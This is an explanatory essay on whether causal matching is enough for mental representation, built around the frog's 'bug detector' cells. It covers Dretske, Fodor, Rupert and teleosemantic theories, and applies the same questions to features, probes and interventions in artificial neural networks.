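# Whether causal matching is enough for representation, and what the features of neural networks are about

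## What a receptor is, and what is asked when we ask whether it represents

In the philosophy of mind and the sciences of the brain, a representation is an internal state that is about something and can be right or wrong about it. For example, a person's belief that it rained last night is about the weather, and it is false if the night was dry. A receptor is a simpler internal state that one kind of condition reliably triggers and that has one kind of effect. Philosophers disagree about whether receptors are very simple representations or only links in a chain of causes, and their standard example is the frog's eye. The disagreement now also matters to people who study artificial neural networks, because they find internal states that respond reliably to one kind of thing and say that those states represent it.

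### The frog

A frog hunts by sight and will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move. It leaps at anything the size of an insect or a worm that moves like one, including a dangled scrap of meat. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) set out to learn what passes from the frog's eye to its brain. Earlier physiologists had tested the frog's retina with small spots of light. Lettvin and colleagues also used objects like those a frog might eat or flee from. They placed the frog facing the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere, fourteen inches across, and recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve while they moved small objects over the inner surface with a magnet held on the outside.

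The fibres fall into four groups. Three respond, roughly, to sharp edges, to moving edges and to dimming. The fourth, the "net convexity detectors", made the paper famous. These fibres fire when a small dark object, three degrees of visual angle or less (under a centimetre at that distance), passes through their patch of the visual field. Changing the general lighting does not affect them. A dark square eight degrees wide produces no response if it enters edge first, but a good one if it enters corner first. Objects lighter than their background have almost no effect. If the object stops inside the patch, the fibre keeps firing, but a tenth of a second of darkness ends the response permanently.

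One test used a large colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's eye view. The cells did not respond when the photograph was waved in front of the eye. They responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the picture, but not when the object was fixed to the picture and the two moved together. Lettvin and colleagues wrote that they were tempted to call these cells "bug perceivers".

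The recordings did not fully support the nickname. The frogs lay motionless on a cork platform, so the experiment linked the cells' firing to the stimulus but not to the strike. Later physiological studies also showed that more of the brain is involved. No single type of retinal cell in frogs or toads proved specific to prey. Cells in the optic tectum, the visual centre where the retinal fibres end, combine input from several retinal types, and some of them respond selectively to prey-like shapes and movements. *A dedicated visual pathway for prey detection in larval zebrafish*, which found retinal fibres tuned to prey-like stimuli in young fish, still describes the frog's cells only as hypothesised bug detectors. Mice have similar cells, but their role in hunting is not yet established, according to *Neurocircuitry of Predatory Hunting*. Philosophers mostly discuss a simplified frog, in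 which one cell links a small dark moving spot to a snap of the tongue. The simplification does little harm as long as the question is what such an arrangement would represent, if anything.

### Vehicle, content, receptor, misrepresentation

The *vehicle* is the physical or computational state that does the representing, if anything does. In the frog, it is the cell's burst of firing. The *content* is what the vehicle represents, or how it represents things as being. The firing might represent that there is a fly at a particular place, or only that something small and dark is moving. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the layout of the land is the content.

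Artiga, in *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, defines a *receptor* as something that is set off by a particular kind of input and produces a very specific effect, which may be a movement or just a pattern of activity further along. Receptors also tend to be largely innate, though Artiga treats this as less central. Artiga uses the word "detector" instead, but without enthusiasm, because it seems to prejudge the issue in favour of representation. The drawbacks of "receptor" are that it wrongly suggests something purely passive and has another use in biology. Biologists call rods and cones receptors, but the philosopher's sense also covers the frog's convexity cell, which is several steps further along the visual pathway. Ganson, in *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, defines a receptor more briefly as something "set up to be set off by a stimulus". *Causal matching*, or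 covariation, is the reliable dependence of a receptor's firing on whatever triggers it.

*Misrepresentation* occurs when a vehicle has a content that does not fit how things are. Suppose an experimenter flicks a dark pellet past the frog, the cell fires and the frog strikes. The firing was false if it meant "fly", true if it meant "small dark moving thing", and neither if it meant nothing. So the mistaken strike does not prove that the frog misrepresented anything. Causal matching does not prove it either, because, as Ganson notes, information in the sense of one event changing the probability of another cannot be inaccurate.

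### Two questions

The pellet case mixes two questions that, as Ramsey (2016) argues in *Untangling two questions about mental representation*, philosophers and cognitive scientists have tended to conflate. The status question is what makes a state function as a representation at all. The content question is what gives a state its content, assuming it is a representation. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, traces the distinction to an earlier book by Ramsey, which named the task of answering the status question the "job description challenge". Meeting the challenge means saying what a state has to do inside a system to count as a representation. Most philosophers agree that the job is, broadly, to stand in for something else, but Ward adds that they have no settled account of what standing in for something takes.

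Whether a signal represents anything is a separate question from what it represents. When light falls on the eye, signals from light-sensitive cells make the pupil narrow. If those signals represent anything, it is fairly clearly the brightness of the light. Ganson and the critics of such claims dispute whether the signals represent brightness or merely pass a cause along to an effect. With the frog, even someone who grants that the cell represents something can be unsure whether it represents flies, food or moving specks, since the cell's firing correlates with all three and each has been proposed as what the cell is for.

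The answers to the content and status questions are not independent, though. On Ramsey's account, as Ward reports it, a representation must have a content, and that content must be relevant to how the system uses the state. A theory that assigned the frog's cell a content that made no difference to anything would therefore answer the content question without showing that the cell is a representation.

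### The same questions about a neural network

An artificial neural network passes its input, such as an image or a stretch of text, through a series of layers. Each layer is made up of units, also called neurons, and each unit produces a number, its activation. The numbers from one layer, written in a row, form an *activation vector* h = (h₁, …, hₙ), which one can picture as a point in a space of n dimensions. A *direction* in that space is another row of n numbers, d, scaled to length one. How far the activation reaches along the direction is the sum

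h · d = h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₙdₙ.

With three units, h = (2, 0, 1) and d = (0.6, 0, 0.8), the sum is 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2. A single unit is the special case where d has a 1 in one place and 0s elsewhere.

Directions matter because single units turned out to be hard to interpret. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recount that early work on image classifiers suggested that individual units encode attributes such as *red* or *vertical edge*. Researchers came to doubt this as networks grew, and many now suppose that a network spreads each attribute over many units, for example as one of many nearly perpendicular directions. One tool for finding candidate directions is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set.

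Researchers call both the attribute and the direction a *feature*, which causes confusion. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams collects examples from a well-known 2020 paper on image networks by Olah and colleagues. The paper uses "features" both for parts of the network, which weights connect to one another, and for dogs' heads and cats' whiskers. To remedy this, Williams uses the philosopher's distinction between vehicle and content. The direction is a candidate vehicle, and the dog's head is a candidate content.

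Researchers mostly use two methods to match directions with attributes. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on activations. The researcher runs many inputs through the network, labels each one (dog, no dog), and fits weights w and a constant b so that w · h + b is positive for the dogs and negative for the rest. If the probe also sorts new inputs correctly, the activations carry the distinction in a form that a weighted sum can detect. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to an activation to see how the output changes. The researcher may set the activation to zero (ablation), swap in the value it had on a different input (patching), or push it along a chosen direction (steering). For instance, *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) identified two neurons in BERT, an early language model, whose activations correlated with the grammatical number of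 words like "this" and "these". Suppressing such a neuron made plural modifiers less probable and most singular ones more probable, and hardly affected words that carry no number.

Suppose a unit in an image classifier gives a high value for photographs of dogs and a low one for photographs of cars and houses. The photographs it responds to show dogs, so it is natural to report that "this unit fires for dogs", but they also show fluffy-looking things, which is Williams's example of a rival content. If the unit also responds to a photograph of a fluffy slipper, it has either misrepresented the slipper as a dog, correctly represented something fluffy, or reacted without representing anything. This is the same problem as the frog's pellet, and more photographs of dogs will not decide between the three descriptions.

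### Three ways of using the word

Scientists often fail to address this difficulty because they mean different things by "represents". In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sort these meanings into three kinds.

The most permissive usage treats representation as *information*. An internal state represents whatever it statistically depends on, as long as the dependence is not spurious. A person's heart rate then represents how excited the person is, and a network's hidden layers represent its input. This usage is convenient for research because a scientist needs only paired measurements of the world and the internal state, and can compare how much of the input different layers retain without first settling what a representation is. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, finds much the same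 usage in neuroscience, where most people are comfortable saying that neurons represent the features they respond to.

The first thing this usage leaves out is error. Baker and colleagues imagine two people looking at the same scene, one of them through prism glasses that flip the image from left to right. The wearer reaches to the left for a cup that is on the right. We might explain the mistake by saying that the wearer's visual system misrepresented where the cup was. But each arrangement of the scene still produces a distinct visual state in the wearer, so the wearer's states carry exactly as much information about the scene as the other person's, even though only the wearer makes a mistake.

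Information also doesn't pick out one content from many. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture, and on this usage it represents all of them. In Poldrack's coarser example, a natural scene on a computer screen strongly activates the primary visual cortex, and from that alone one could call the area a detector of scenes, of edges or of images on computer screens. Experimenters narrow the options by breaking the stimulus into parts, or by fitting statistical models that estimate what each property contributes on its own, but they can use such a model to compare only the properties that somebody included in it.

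A stricter usage requires that the information be *usable*, meaning that it is relevant to some goal of the system, in a format that later processing could read, or both. The typical test is a linear probe, which tries to extract the information using a weighted sum of the activity. The retina carries information about which object a person is looking at, but a linear probe can't extract it. It can extract certain object categories from activity in the infero-temporal cortex, much further along the visual pathway. Researchers can therefore say that the stages in between make the information easier to extract, even though processing can never add information about the input. The stricter usage also allows for error, relative to a task. For example, people often see faces in electrical outlets. If a brain area responds to both faces and outlets, then judged only by the information it carries,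 it represents "face or outlet" and is never wrong. But if the task is to recognise other people, its response to an outlet counts as a mistake.

The drawback is that the researcher chooses the task and the decoder, and the data don't determine either choice. Information can also be easy to decode from a state in a brain or a network even when nothing downstream uses it.

The third usage therefore reserves the word for information that the system *uses*. Many parts of a monkey's nervous system carry information about the movement of dots on a screen. Neuroscientists single out one area, MT, partly because interfering with it changes the monkey's judgement of which way the dots are going. Baker and colleagues hold that, by the same standard, a state in a language model that merely correlates with a concept does not qualify unless interventions on it change the output in predictable ways. This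 usage also lets us study the prism wearer's mistake, because we can ask how the visual state guides the reaching hand and how the person misuses intact information about the cup.

Knowing how a state is used still does not settle what it represents. Researchers have known for decades, as Baker and colleagues remark, that the frog's tectum responds to moving dark spots and mediates the capture of prey, but the argument over whether it represents frog food or small moving objects continues. Nor is affecting behaviour enough to give a state content, since a stroke would also change the frog's hunting and nobody thinks a stroke represents anything. Requiring use also excludes states that have no effect yet, such as the memory of a foreign phrase that someone has learned by sound but does not yet understand.

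Baker and colleagues think each usage suits its own kind of research, and they do not rank the usages. They informally polled visitors to their poster at a neuroscience conference in 2024, asking which usage the visitors had in mind when they thought about representation and which they relied on in print. Some thought in terms of use but published in terms of usability, others thought in terms of usability but published in terms of information, and nobody reported the reverse.

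### The positions

Most philosophers want a single answer to the status question, but they disagree about what representation requires beyond causal matching. On the most permissive view, a state represents whatever reliably causes it. A second view adds that the state must have a function, so the frog's cell represents what it is supposed to respond to and can fail. Ganson calls those who count such states as representations "liberals" and their opponents "chauvinists". Artiga, a liberal, concedes that most philosophers who have taken up the question are chauvinists. Some chauvinists hold that representation requires an internal model, a set of states whose relations mirror relations in the world and which the system can consult in place of the world. Others require explicit content, which has its own vehicle that later processing can read, as opposed to content merely built into how the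 system works. Another view concerns origins and holds that representation starts with receptors and richer kinds of content develop from them.

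## The view that reliable causation is enough

The most permissive of these views is that a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Few philosophers have defended this view without qualification, because most states have many causes and it seems wrong to say that a state represents all of them. The well-known causal theories start from this idea and add conditions meant to pick out the causes that count.

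### Why start with causes?

An older idea was that a representation resembles what it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* recounts an objection that Dennis Stampe raised in 1977. Suppose someone photographs Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The picture looks as much like Trudy as like Judy, and a bad picture may look like neither, but it is still a picture of Judy because she was in front of the camera. Resemblance also runs in both directions, so Judy resembles the photograph, but she does not represent it.

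Causal theories also appeal to philosophers who want to explain content without presupposing it. A red octagon means "stop" because people have arranged that it should. The thoughts people use to make such arrangements can't get their content in the same way, and infants seem to have contentful states before they understand any language. A causal theory uses only physical events and the regularities between them. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a summary of his 1981 book, Dretske (1983) held that information in this sense existed before we did and was the raw material of minds.

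The approach therefore applies to any system. Dretske said that fuel gauges, thermometers and neurons carry information, and we can say the same of a unit in an artificial network. The approach also fits how many neuroscientists and machine learning researchers use the word "represents". Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, defends this practice on methodological grounds. For Rupert, the relation between a representation and its content is a theoretical posit, which scientists may define as they see fit, within limits, and should then judge by how well it helps to explain intelligent behaviour. On this view, the defined relation need not match "informing" in the everyday sense.

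The theories differ over which causal relation matters. Stampe appealed to what causes a state in normal conditions, and Dretske to the information the state carries. Jerry Fodor, in books published in 1987 and 1990, appealed to laws connecting properties, and Rupert to how efficiently a kind of thing triggers the state.

### Dretske's definition and its weaker relatives

Let r be a signal, such as the reading on a fuel gauge, and let k be whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. On Dretske's definition, r carries the information that s is F when

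P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

The gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank if its reading makes this certain and it wasn't certain already. Whether a signal makes something certain can depend heavily on background knowledge. If I know that your knight must be on one of two squares, because your own pieces occupy the others it could have reached, then learning that it isn't on one gives me the information that it is on the other.

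Dretske gave three reasons for demanding a probability of 1. With a lower threshold, say 0.9, a signal could carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G, each with probability 0.91, without carrying the information that s is both. Copying could also lose information. If C makes B 0.91 probable and B makes A 0.91 probable, C may leave A below the threshold even though each step meets it. Finally, any lower threshold would be arbitrary and would allow someone to have information without the corresponding knowledge. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red and 6 white balls doesn't know that it is red, though the probability is 0.94. In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's work, Suppes called the requirement a mistake, though not one fatal to the general plan.

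One objection is that nothing in nature is that reliable. Dretske replied that we always calculate such probabilities against background conditions that we hold fixed, which he called the channel conditions. When engineers describe what a voltmeter's needle indicates, they ignore the possibility that the spring could suddenly go soft. Dretske admitted that the choice of what to hold fixed is partly pragmatic.

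The dependence must also be lawful. A thermometer carries information about its own room but not about the room next door, even if both are at 72°F, because it would give the same reading if the other room were colder. This requirement makes information selective in some of the ways that thought is. If all the nearby spheres happen to be plastic, a neural state can carry the information that something is spherical without carrying the information that it is plastic.

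Information in Dretske's sense, like the looser notion that many scientists use, can't be false and doesn't single out one content. A signal that something is square is also a signal that it is a rectangle, that it is not a circle, and that it is either a circle or a square. If the sound of a doorbell carries the information that the bell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then the sound also carries the information that someone is pressing the button.

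The weaker, probabilistic versions drop the demand for certainty. They ask only how far the signal shifts the probability of a condition, which we can measure by

log₂ [P(F | r) / P(F)].

The *mutual information* between signal and condition is the average of this quantity over all combinations of the two, weighted by how often each combination occurs. It is zero if they are independent and grows as one becomes a better guide to the other. Roche and Sober point out in *Disjunction and Distality* that some philosophers also use "mutual information" for the single, unaveraged term. Isaac (2018) proposes that a signal's informational content consists entirely of a list of log probability ratios.

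### The frog's cell in numbers

Suppose that, at a given moment, the chance of a fly in the cell's patch of the visual field is 0.08, the chance of some other small dark moving thing is 0.02, and the chance of neither is 0.90. The cell fires with probability 0.9 if there is any small dark mover, fly or not, and with probability 0.01 otherwise. Then

P(firing) = 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.099

P(fly | firing) = (0.9 × 0.08) / 0.099 ≈ 0.73

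P(mover | firing) = (0.9 × 0.10) / 0.099 ≈ 0.91.

Neither probability is 1, so strictly speaking the firing doesn't carry the information that there is a fly or that there is a mover. We could treat the stray firings as breakdowns of the channel and set their probability to zero. The probability of a mover given firing then rises to 1, but the probability of a fly rises only to 0.8. On Dretske's definition, the cell would then carry the information that something small and dark is moving, but still not that there is a fly.

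The weaker measures don't favour the fly either. Firing makes a fly about nine times as probable, a shift of 3.2 bits, but it raises the probability of a mover, and of a mover that isn't a fly, by exactly the same factor. The mutual information between firing and the presence of a mover is about 0.35 bits, compared with 0.25 bits for a fly.

### The disjunction problem

A small dark mover, in this example, is just a fly or some other small dark mover. Whenever there is a fly there is also a mover, so for any state r and any conditions F and G,

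P(F or G | r) ≥ P(F | r).

The wider content always fits at least as well. If we add shadows and stray electrical noise to the list, the probability reaches 1, the content becomes "whatever makes this cell fire", and the cell is never wrong. If a state represents what it best indicates, the frog that strikes at a pellet has made no mistake about what is in front of it. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem* in 1984. In the usual example, a person sees a fox in bad light and takes it for a dog. To count that as an error, we need a reason to say that the person's mental symbol means "dog" and not "dog or fox in bad light".

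Stampe's appeal to normal conditions seems to provide one, since people do not normally confuse dogs with foxes in good light. Fodor replied that if only dogs trigger the symbol in good light, it might mean "dog in good light". Even if it means "dog" in good light, we still need a reason to think that it keeps that meaning in bad light. The proposal hardly helps with the frog, because pellets trigger the cell even in good light.

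Another response is to use positive correlation as the measure. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, observe that if a belief's content is whatever the belief is positively correlated with, misrepresentation is possible, because one of two correlated things can occur without the other. The frog's firing is positively correlated with flies, so a firing caused by a pellet could misrepresent the pellet as a fly. But the firing is also positively correlated with movers, and with movers that aren't flies, whose probability it raises from 0.02 to 0.18. Correlation therefore allows for error here but doesn't determine which of these the firing represents.

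We could also reverse the probability and ask how likely the cell is to fire given each condition. The rate for a wider class is an average over the narrower classes within it, so it can't exceed the highest of their rates. If the cell fired for 90 per cent of flies but only half of the other movers, its rate for movers as a whole would be 82 per cent, and this test would favour "fly". In the original example the rates are equal, so the test gives no reason to prefer either content.

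### The distance problem

A fly alters the pattern of light reaching the eye, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image sets off activity that leads to the cell's firing. All of these causes covary with the firing, so why say that the cell represents a fly, or even a small dark mover, rather than a small dark image on the retina?

The cell's firing may match the image on the retina better than it matches the mover. Suppose that the cell fires whenever a small dark image crosses its patch of retina and at no other time. All the unreliability then arises between the pond and the retina. One mover in ten casts no such image, perhaps because a leaf hides it, and in one per cent of moments without a mover, something else casts one. These assumptions reproduce every figure in the frog example, but the probability of an image given firing and the probability of firing given an image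 are both 1. On Dretske's definition, the firing therefore carries the information that there is an image on the retina and no information about anything in the pond.

Roche and Sober prove a general version of this result. They assume that each event in a chain raises the probability of later ones, and that once it is settled whether the nearer cause occurred, the farther cause makes no difference to the probability of the state. It follows that the state is always more probable given the nearer cause than given the farther one. This is because, as before, the chance of firing given a fly is an average of the chance of firing with an image and the lower chance of firing without one.

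One measure, the probability of the cause given the state, can favour the distant cause. A person can recognise a dog by many sights and sounds, so when the person's dog symbol is active, "dog" may be more probable than any one of the sensory patterns that can trigger the symbol. But wider contents always do at least as well on this measure, so the list of all the patterns joined by "or" may beat "dog". Roche and Sober examined eight basic probabilistic theories, two of them equivalent, and 240 combinations. Some can solve the disjunction problem and some can solve the distance problem, but none can solve both. They found one unusual measure, based on squared probabilities, that passes their tests, but it fails once we add the condition that both rival causes make the state more probable, as flies and pellets do for the frog.

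Schulte (2018) proposed that sensory states are about distant objects only if they are produced by a constancy mechanism, which keeps perceived size or shape stable while the retinal image changes. Schulte added a condition to exclude disjunctive contents, and *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* objects, among other things, that this condition is ad hoc.

### Fixing content during learning

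Dretske knew that information can't be false, so he explained error by what happens after learning. A teacher shows a child birds and other animals and corrects the child's answers until some internal structure responds consistently to the information that something is a bird. That structure then has "bird" as its content. If the child later calls an aeroplane a bird, the aeroplane has triggered a structure that developed to carry information about birds, and the child has a false belief.

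Fodor's first objection was that learning has no clear end. Children use a word rightly and wrongly for a long time, and adults go on adjusting their concepts. His second was that we must also count what would have caused the thought during training. Suppose that a child who has just learned "dog" sees a fox and thinks "dog". The fox would have had the same effect a day earlier, during the training, so we could just as well say that the child learned "dog or fox". If we say that the child learned "dog" because the teacher meant to teach it, we are explaining the content of the child's thought by an intention that already has content.

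Dretske had a partial answer. All water contains oxygen, so every signal that teaches a child about water also carries information about oxygen. But the child won't respond to rust or air, which also contain oxygen. Content depends on which properties of the signal cause the response, and we can find these by testing new samples. This test rules out oxygen, but it gives the frog's cell the wider content "small, dark, moving thing" rather than "fly". If a frog grew up in a tank where flies were the only small dark things that moved, its cell would still respond to a pellet, because the cell is sensitive to size, darkness and movement. Receptors also tend to be largely innate, so many of them have no learning period that could fix their content.

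### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor wanted to explain how a symbol keeps its meaning even when something other than what it means causes it. Philosophers call this the robustness of meaning. A fox can make me think "dog", and so can the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?", but in both cases I am still thinking of dogs. Fodor proposed that these other causal links exist only because dogs cause "dog" thoughts.

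To apply the test, we imagine breaking one link at a time. If dogs no longer triggered the symbol, foxes would no longer trigger it either, since they did so only because they looked like dogs. If foxes no longer triggered it, perhaps because I had learned to tell the two apart, dogs still would. The fox link depends on the dog link and not the other way round, so the dependence is *asymmetric*. A symbol S therefore means X if three conditions hold:

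1. It is a law that Xs cause S.
2. If anything that isn't an X causes S, its doing so depends asymmetrically on Xs' causing S.
3. The dependence holds at the present moment, and isn't just a matter of history.

Pavlov's dogs show why Fodor needed the third condition. They came to salivate at a bell only because they already salivated at food, but salivation doesn't mean food. The test is therefore whether breaking the food link now would also break the bell link, since the order in which the links formed is not enough.

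This theory handles the fox case well, and it solves the disjunction problem directly, because the link from "dog or fox" depends on the link from dogs. The objections concern cases where the dependence is missing or runs both ways. A well-placed electrode could activate the relevant neurons even if dogs never did, so the second condition fails for nearly any brain state. The dependence runs both ways when people can't tell two things apart, as when they applied "jade" to both jadeite and nephrite. Anything that stopped one mineral from triggering the thought would have stopped the other too, so the theory assigns the thought neither content.

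The distance problem also returns. Dogs affect the symbol through many types of retinal image, as well as through barks and smells, and the dog link could survive the loss of any one of them, so no single link is basic. If dogs affected the symbol through only one type of retinal image, breaking the image link would break the dog link too, whereas a change in how dogs look would break only the dog link. The symbol would then mean the image. For the frog, the test favours "small dark mover" over "fly", because if flies turned white, the cell would stop responding to them but still respond to other small dark movers. The same reasoning then favours the retinal image over the mover.

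Another objection is that Fodor may have assumed what he set out to explain. On his account, foxes can cause a certain neural event only because dogs can. The natural explanation is that the event means "dog" and we mistake foxes for dogs. But that explanation already relies on the event's meaning, which Fodor needed to derive from the dependence. *Asymmetrical dependence between causal laws does not account for meaning (1998)* also rejects the proposal.

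### The best-test theory

Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, proposes that a mental term refers to the natural kind with the highest *success rate* for that term. A kind's success rate is the number of times its members have caused the term, divided by the number of times they have caused any mental term. Horses may cause only 5 per cent of a person's "horse" thoughts, since most arise from conversation and trains of thought. But when a horse makes the person think of anything, "horse" is nearly always among the thoughts, so the success rate of horses is around 99 per cent. Cows on dark nights sometimes cause "horse" too, but cows usually cause "cow", so their success rate for "horse" is low.

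The most efficient cause needn't be the most frequent. In an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia, one kind of thing triggers a term on four of six encounters and another on three of three, and the term refers to the second. Including both kinds in the content lowers the rate to seven of nine, so widening the content gives no advantage under the theory.

Rupert's theory does favour narrower candidates for what a term refers to. Typical tigers are better than tigers in general at making people think "tiger", and tigers in good light are better still. Ryder (2006), in *On thinking of kinds*, raises this as a general problem for theories based on covariation: a symbol always covaries better with a kind in ideal conditions than with the kind itself. Rupert's main defence is to admit only natural kinds as candidates, meaning kinds that are useful in the natural sciences. "Typical tiger" and "cow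 on a dark night" are not among them. Rupert argues that someone who wants to explain reference in the terms of those sciences has no reason to consider categories from outside them, and that psychology does better on the assumption that terms like "tiger" refer to natural kinds.

Ryder objects to restrictions of this sort. We find some categories natural partly because our minds represent the world that way, and a theory of content should explain this instead of relying on it. Restricting all content to scientific kinds would also leave out much of what people think about. Rupert would accept the second point as a limit of scope, because his theory covers only natural-kind terms that are simple and whose reference doesn't depend on the thinker's intentions. His most likely example is an infant's term for "object". Even within this scope, choosing the referent by efficiency can give the wrong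 answer. A child who has rarely met a pig may respond more reliably to "What animal goes oink?" than to pigs, and on this theory the child's term would then refer to the question.

A single receptor brings the disjunction problem back. If the frog had only one mental term, every natural kind that ever triggered it would have a success rate of 100 per cent, because there would be no other term for that kind to cause. Rupert lets a term refer to every kind that ties for the highest success rate, so the frog's term would refer to all of these kinds and would be right every time. Rupert might accept this result, because the theory is about human thought, in which much processing comes between a mental term and any action. Rupert doubts that frogs and other creatures with fixed responses are a good guide to human thought.

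### Matching as one ingredient

Causal matching is still relevant to content because it rules out many candidates. For example, changes in the general lighting don't affect the frog's convexity cells, so nobody proposes that the cells represent dusk. But matching doesn't determine which of a few closely related things they represent, such as flies, small dark moving objects, or images of them.

Most causal theorists also never claimed that causation explains all content. Stampe, Dretske and Fodor gave conditions that are sufficient for content but not necessary, partly because nobody has causal contact with the addition function or with unicorns. On Rupert's later and even more modest view, states that covary with things in the world become mental representations when they guide intelligent behaviour partly because of that covariation, and when the system's distinctively cognitive processes,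 such as learning from error, use that covariation. Rupert takes no stand on whether such states count as representations outside a mind.

Angela Mendelovici has questioned even this reduced role. People might represent objects as intrinsically heavy, and infer that a rock that is hard to lift on Earth would be just as hard to lift on the Moon. No object is intrinsically heavy, so the representation was never caused by something with that property, and it is wrong in the same way every time. It is disputable whether any actual mental state is like this, but if such a state is possible, a theory that requires a matching cause for every content is too strict.

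One contributor to the online discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* thinks that no naturalistic theory so far, causal or otherwise, picks out content as precise as we take our thoughts to have. Roche and Sober are less pessimistic. They compare the probabilistic approach to a research programme in biology, where failure to solve a particular problem so far is no reason to abandon the programme. But if the frog makes an error when it strikes at a pellet, its cell must have failed to meet some standard, and the probabilities alone do not supply one. Dretske later looked for that standard in an indicator's function.

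## The view that matching plus a function is enough

Biologists describe organs as having functions that they can fail to perform. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. Dretske later applied this idea to the frog's cell. If the cell has the function of indicating one particular thing, then firing when that thing is absent is an error, even if the firing has an ordinary cause. Theories of this type, called *teleosemantics*, are the main defence of the claim that receptors already represent.

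### Functions without a designer

The functions can't depend on anyone's intentions, because intentions themselves have content, which is what the theory is trying to explain. Most teleosemanticists therefore hold that a trait's function depends on its history. In Larry Wright's 1973 formula, the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there, and X is there because it results in Z. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive and reproduce, so only the pumping explains why there are hearts now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* stresses that the resulting norm is descriptive. A heart that can't pump is defective by the standard of what past hearts did, but this doesn't imply anything about what anyone ought to do.

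Wright's formula is too broad. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, cites the case of a leaking gas hose that keeps leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes to mend it. The leak helps explain why the hose is still there and still leaking, but leaking is not the hose's function. Most theories therefore restrict functions to those created by certain processes, usually natural selection and some kinds of learning.

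### Dretske on recruitment

In Dretske's 1988 account, an internal state R first indicates a condition in which some movement would benefit the animal. Selection or learning then connects R to that movement because R indicates the condition. From then on, R has the function of indicating the condition, and so represents it.

Artiga illustrates this with crickets, which bats hunt by ultrasound. When a neuron called AN2 detects the ultrasound, it makes the cricket steer away. In Dretske's terms, a bat overhead is the *triggering* cause of a particular firing. The *structuring* cause, which explains why the firing leads to an escape rather than some other movement, is that AN2's firing indicated bats in the past. Dretske thought that such a fact could explain an individual's behaviour only if the individual had learned the connection. He argued that if an innate bat signal began to indicate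 a mate instead, the insect would still flee. Artiga replies that an insect that had learned the signal would also flee if it had not yet had time to learn from the change.

In 1986, Dretske himself raised a more serious problem, using marine bacteria that live without oxygen. They contain magnetosomes, tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field. In the bacteria's home waters, following the field towards magnetic north takes them down to sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up and die. This is a natural case of misrepresentation if the magnetosomes have the function of indicating oxygen-poor water. But we could equally say that their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly. The bacteria's history supports both descriptions, since their ancestors found oxygen-poor water by following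 the field.

Dretske first responded by restricting determinate content to creatures that can learn new cues for the same thing, since no fixed list of nearby causes would then exhaust what the state indicates. Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete once the creature dies. The restriction would also deny determinate content to innate perception, and in 1988 Dretske dropped it as a condition on having content. He kept the requirement that indication be certain under the right background conditions, which means that a state can't occur without the thing it indicates while selection or learning is giving it its function. Fodor doubted that conditions are often good enough to guarantee this.

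### The producer and the consumer

Karen Neander looks at the system that produces the state. On her account, a visual system has a *response function* when selection favoured it because a certain kind of thing caused it to go into a certain state. The frog's visual pathways respond to things that are small, dark and moving. They are not sensitive to nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured them for responding to it. Neander therefore holds that the cell represents something small, dark and moving. Such things were often food, which explains why the response was useful, but she doesn't count that fact as part of the content.

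This leaves the frog less room for error, but it can still misrepresent. A frog with a damaged thalamus misrepresents when it tries to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs. Neander thinks it is right that a healthy frog striking at a pellet does not misrepresent, because nothing in the frog has malfunctioned. She also thinks this fits the science of vision, in which the visible surfaces of things come before their hidden properties.

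Neander adds a condition so that the content is not just the image on the retina. Selection must have favoured responding to the image as a means of responding to the mover, and not the other way round. The order matters because means-end reasoning would otherwise extend the content from the mover to the food. Bergman (2021) says in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* that many philosophers think this condition does not work.

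Ruth Millikan starts instead with the *consumer*, the system that takes in the state and acts on it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, the consumers are the nearby beavers that dive for cover. To find the content, Millikan asks what had to be true on past occasions when the consumer's response helped such systems survive. The frog's prey-catching system helped frogs survive only when there was food where the frog struck, so the cell's firing means that there is food there. For the systems that use the magnetosome, Millikan writes, the only thing that matters is "that the magnet point in the direction of lesser oxygen". The pellet and the bar magnet therefore both produce errors. The state doesn't have to be reliable, as long as it was right often enough for the response to aid survival.

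But success depended on much besides food. Oxygen and gravity were necessary too, but Millikan can exclude them, because on her theory content includes only conditions that vary with the representation. Other necessary conditions do vary. For a frog, these include the fly being free of infection and no crow standing by. Neander raises the same problem with the male hoverfly, which chases females. Only females that were fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs contributed to later generations, so on Millikan's theory a male who chases an infertile female would be misrepresenting her. David Papineau tries to avoid this problem by counting only what the consumer does on its own, which in the frog is to catch flying insects. Bergman asks why the job isn't to catch *non-poisonous* flying insects, since the frog has no other system for screening out the poisonous ones.

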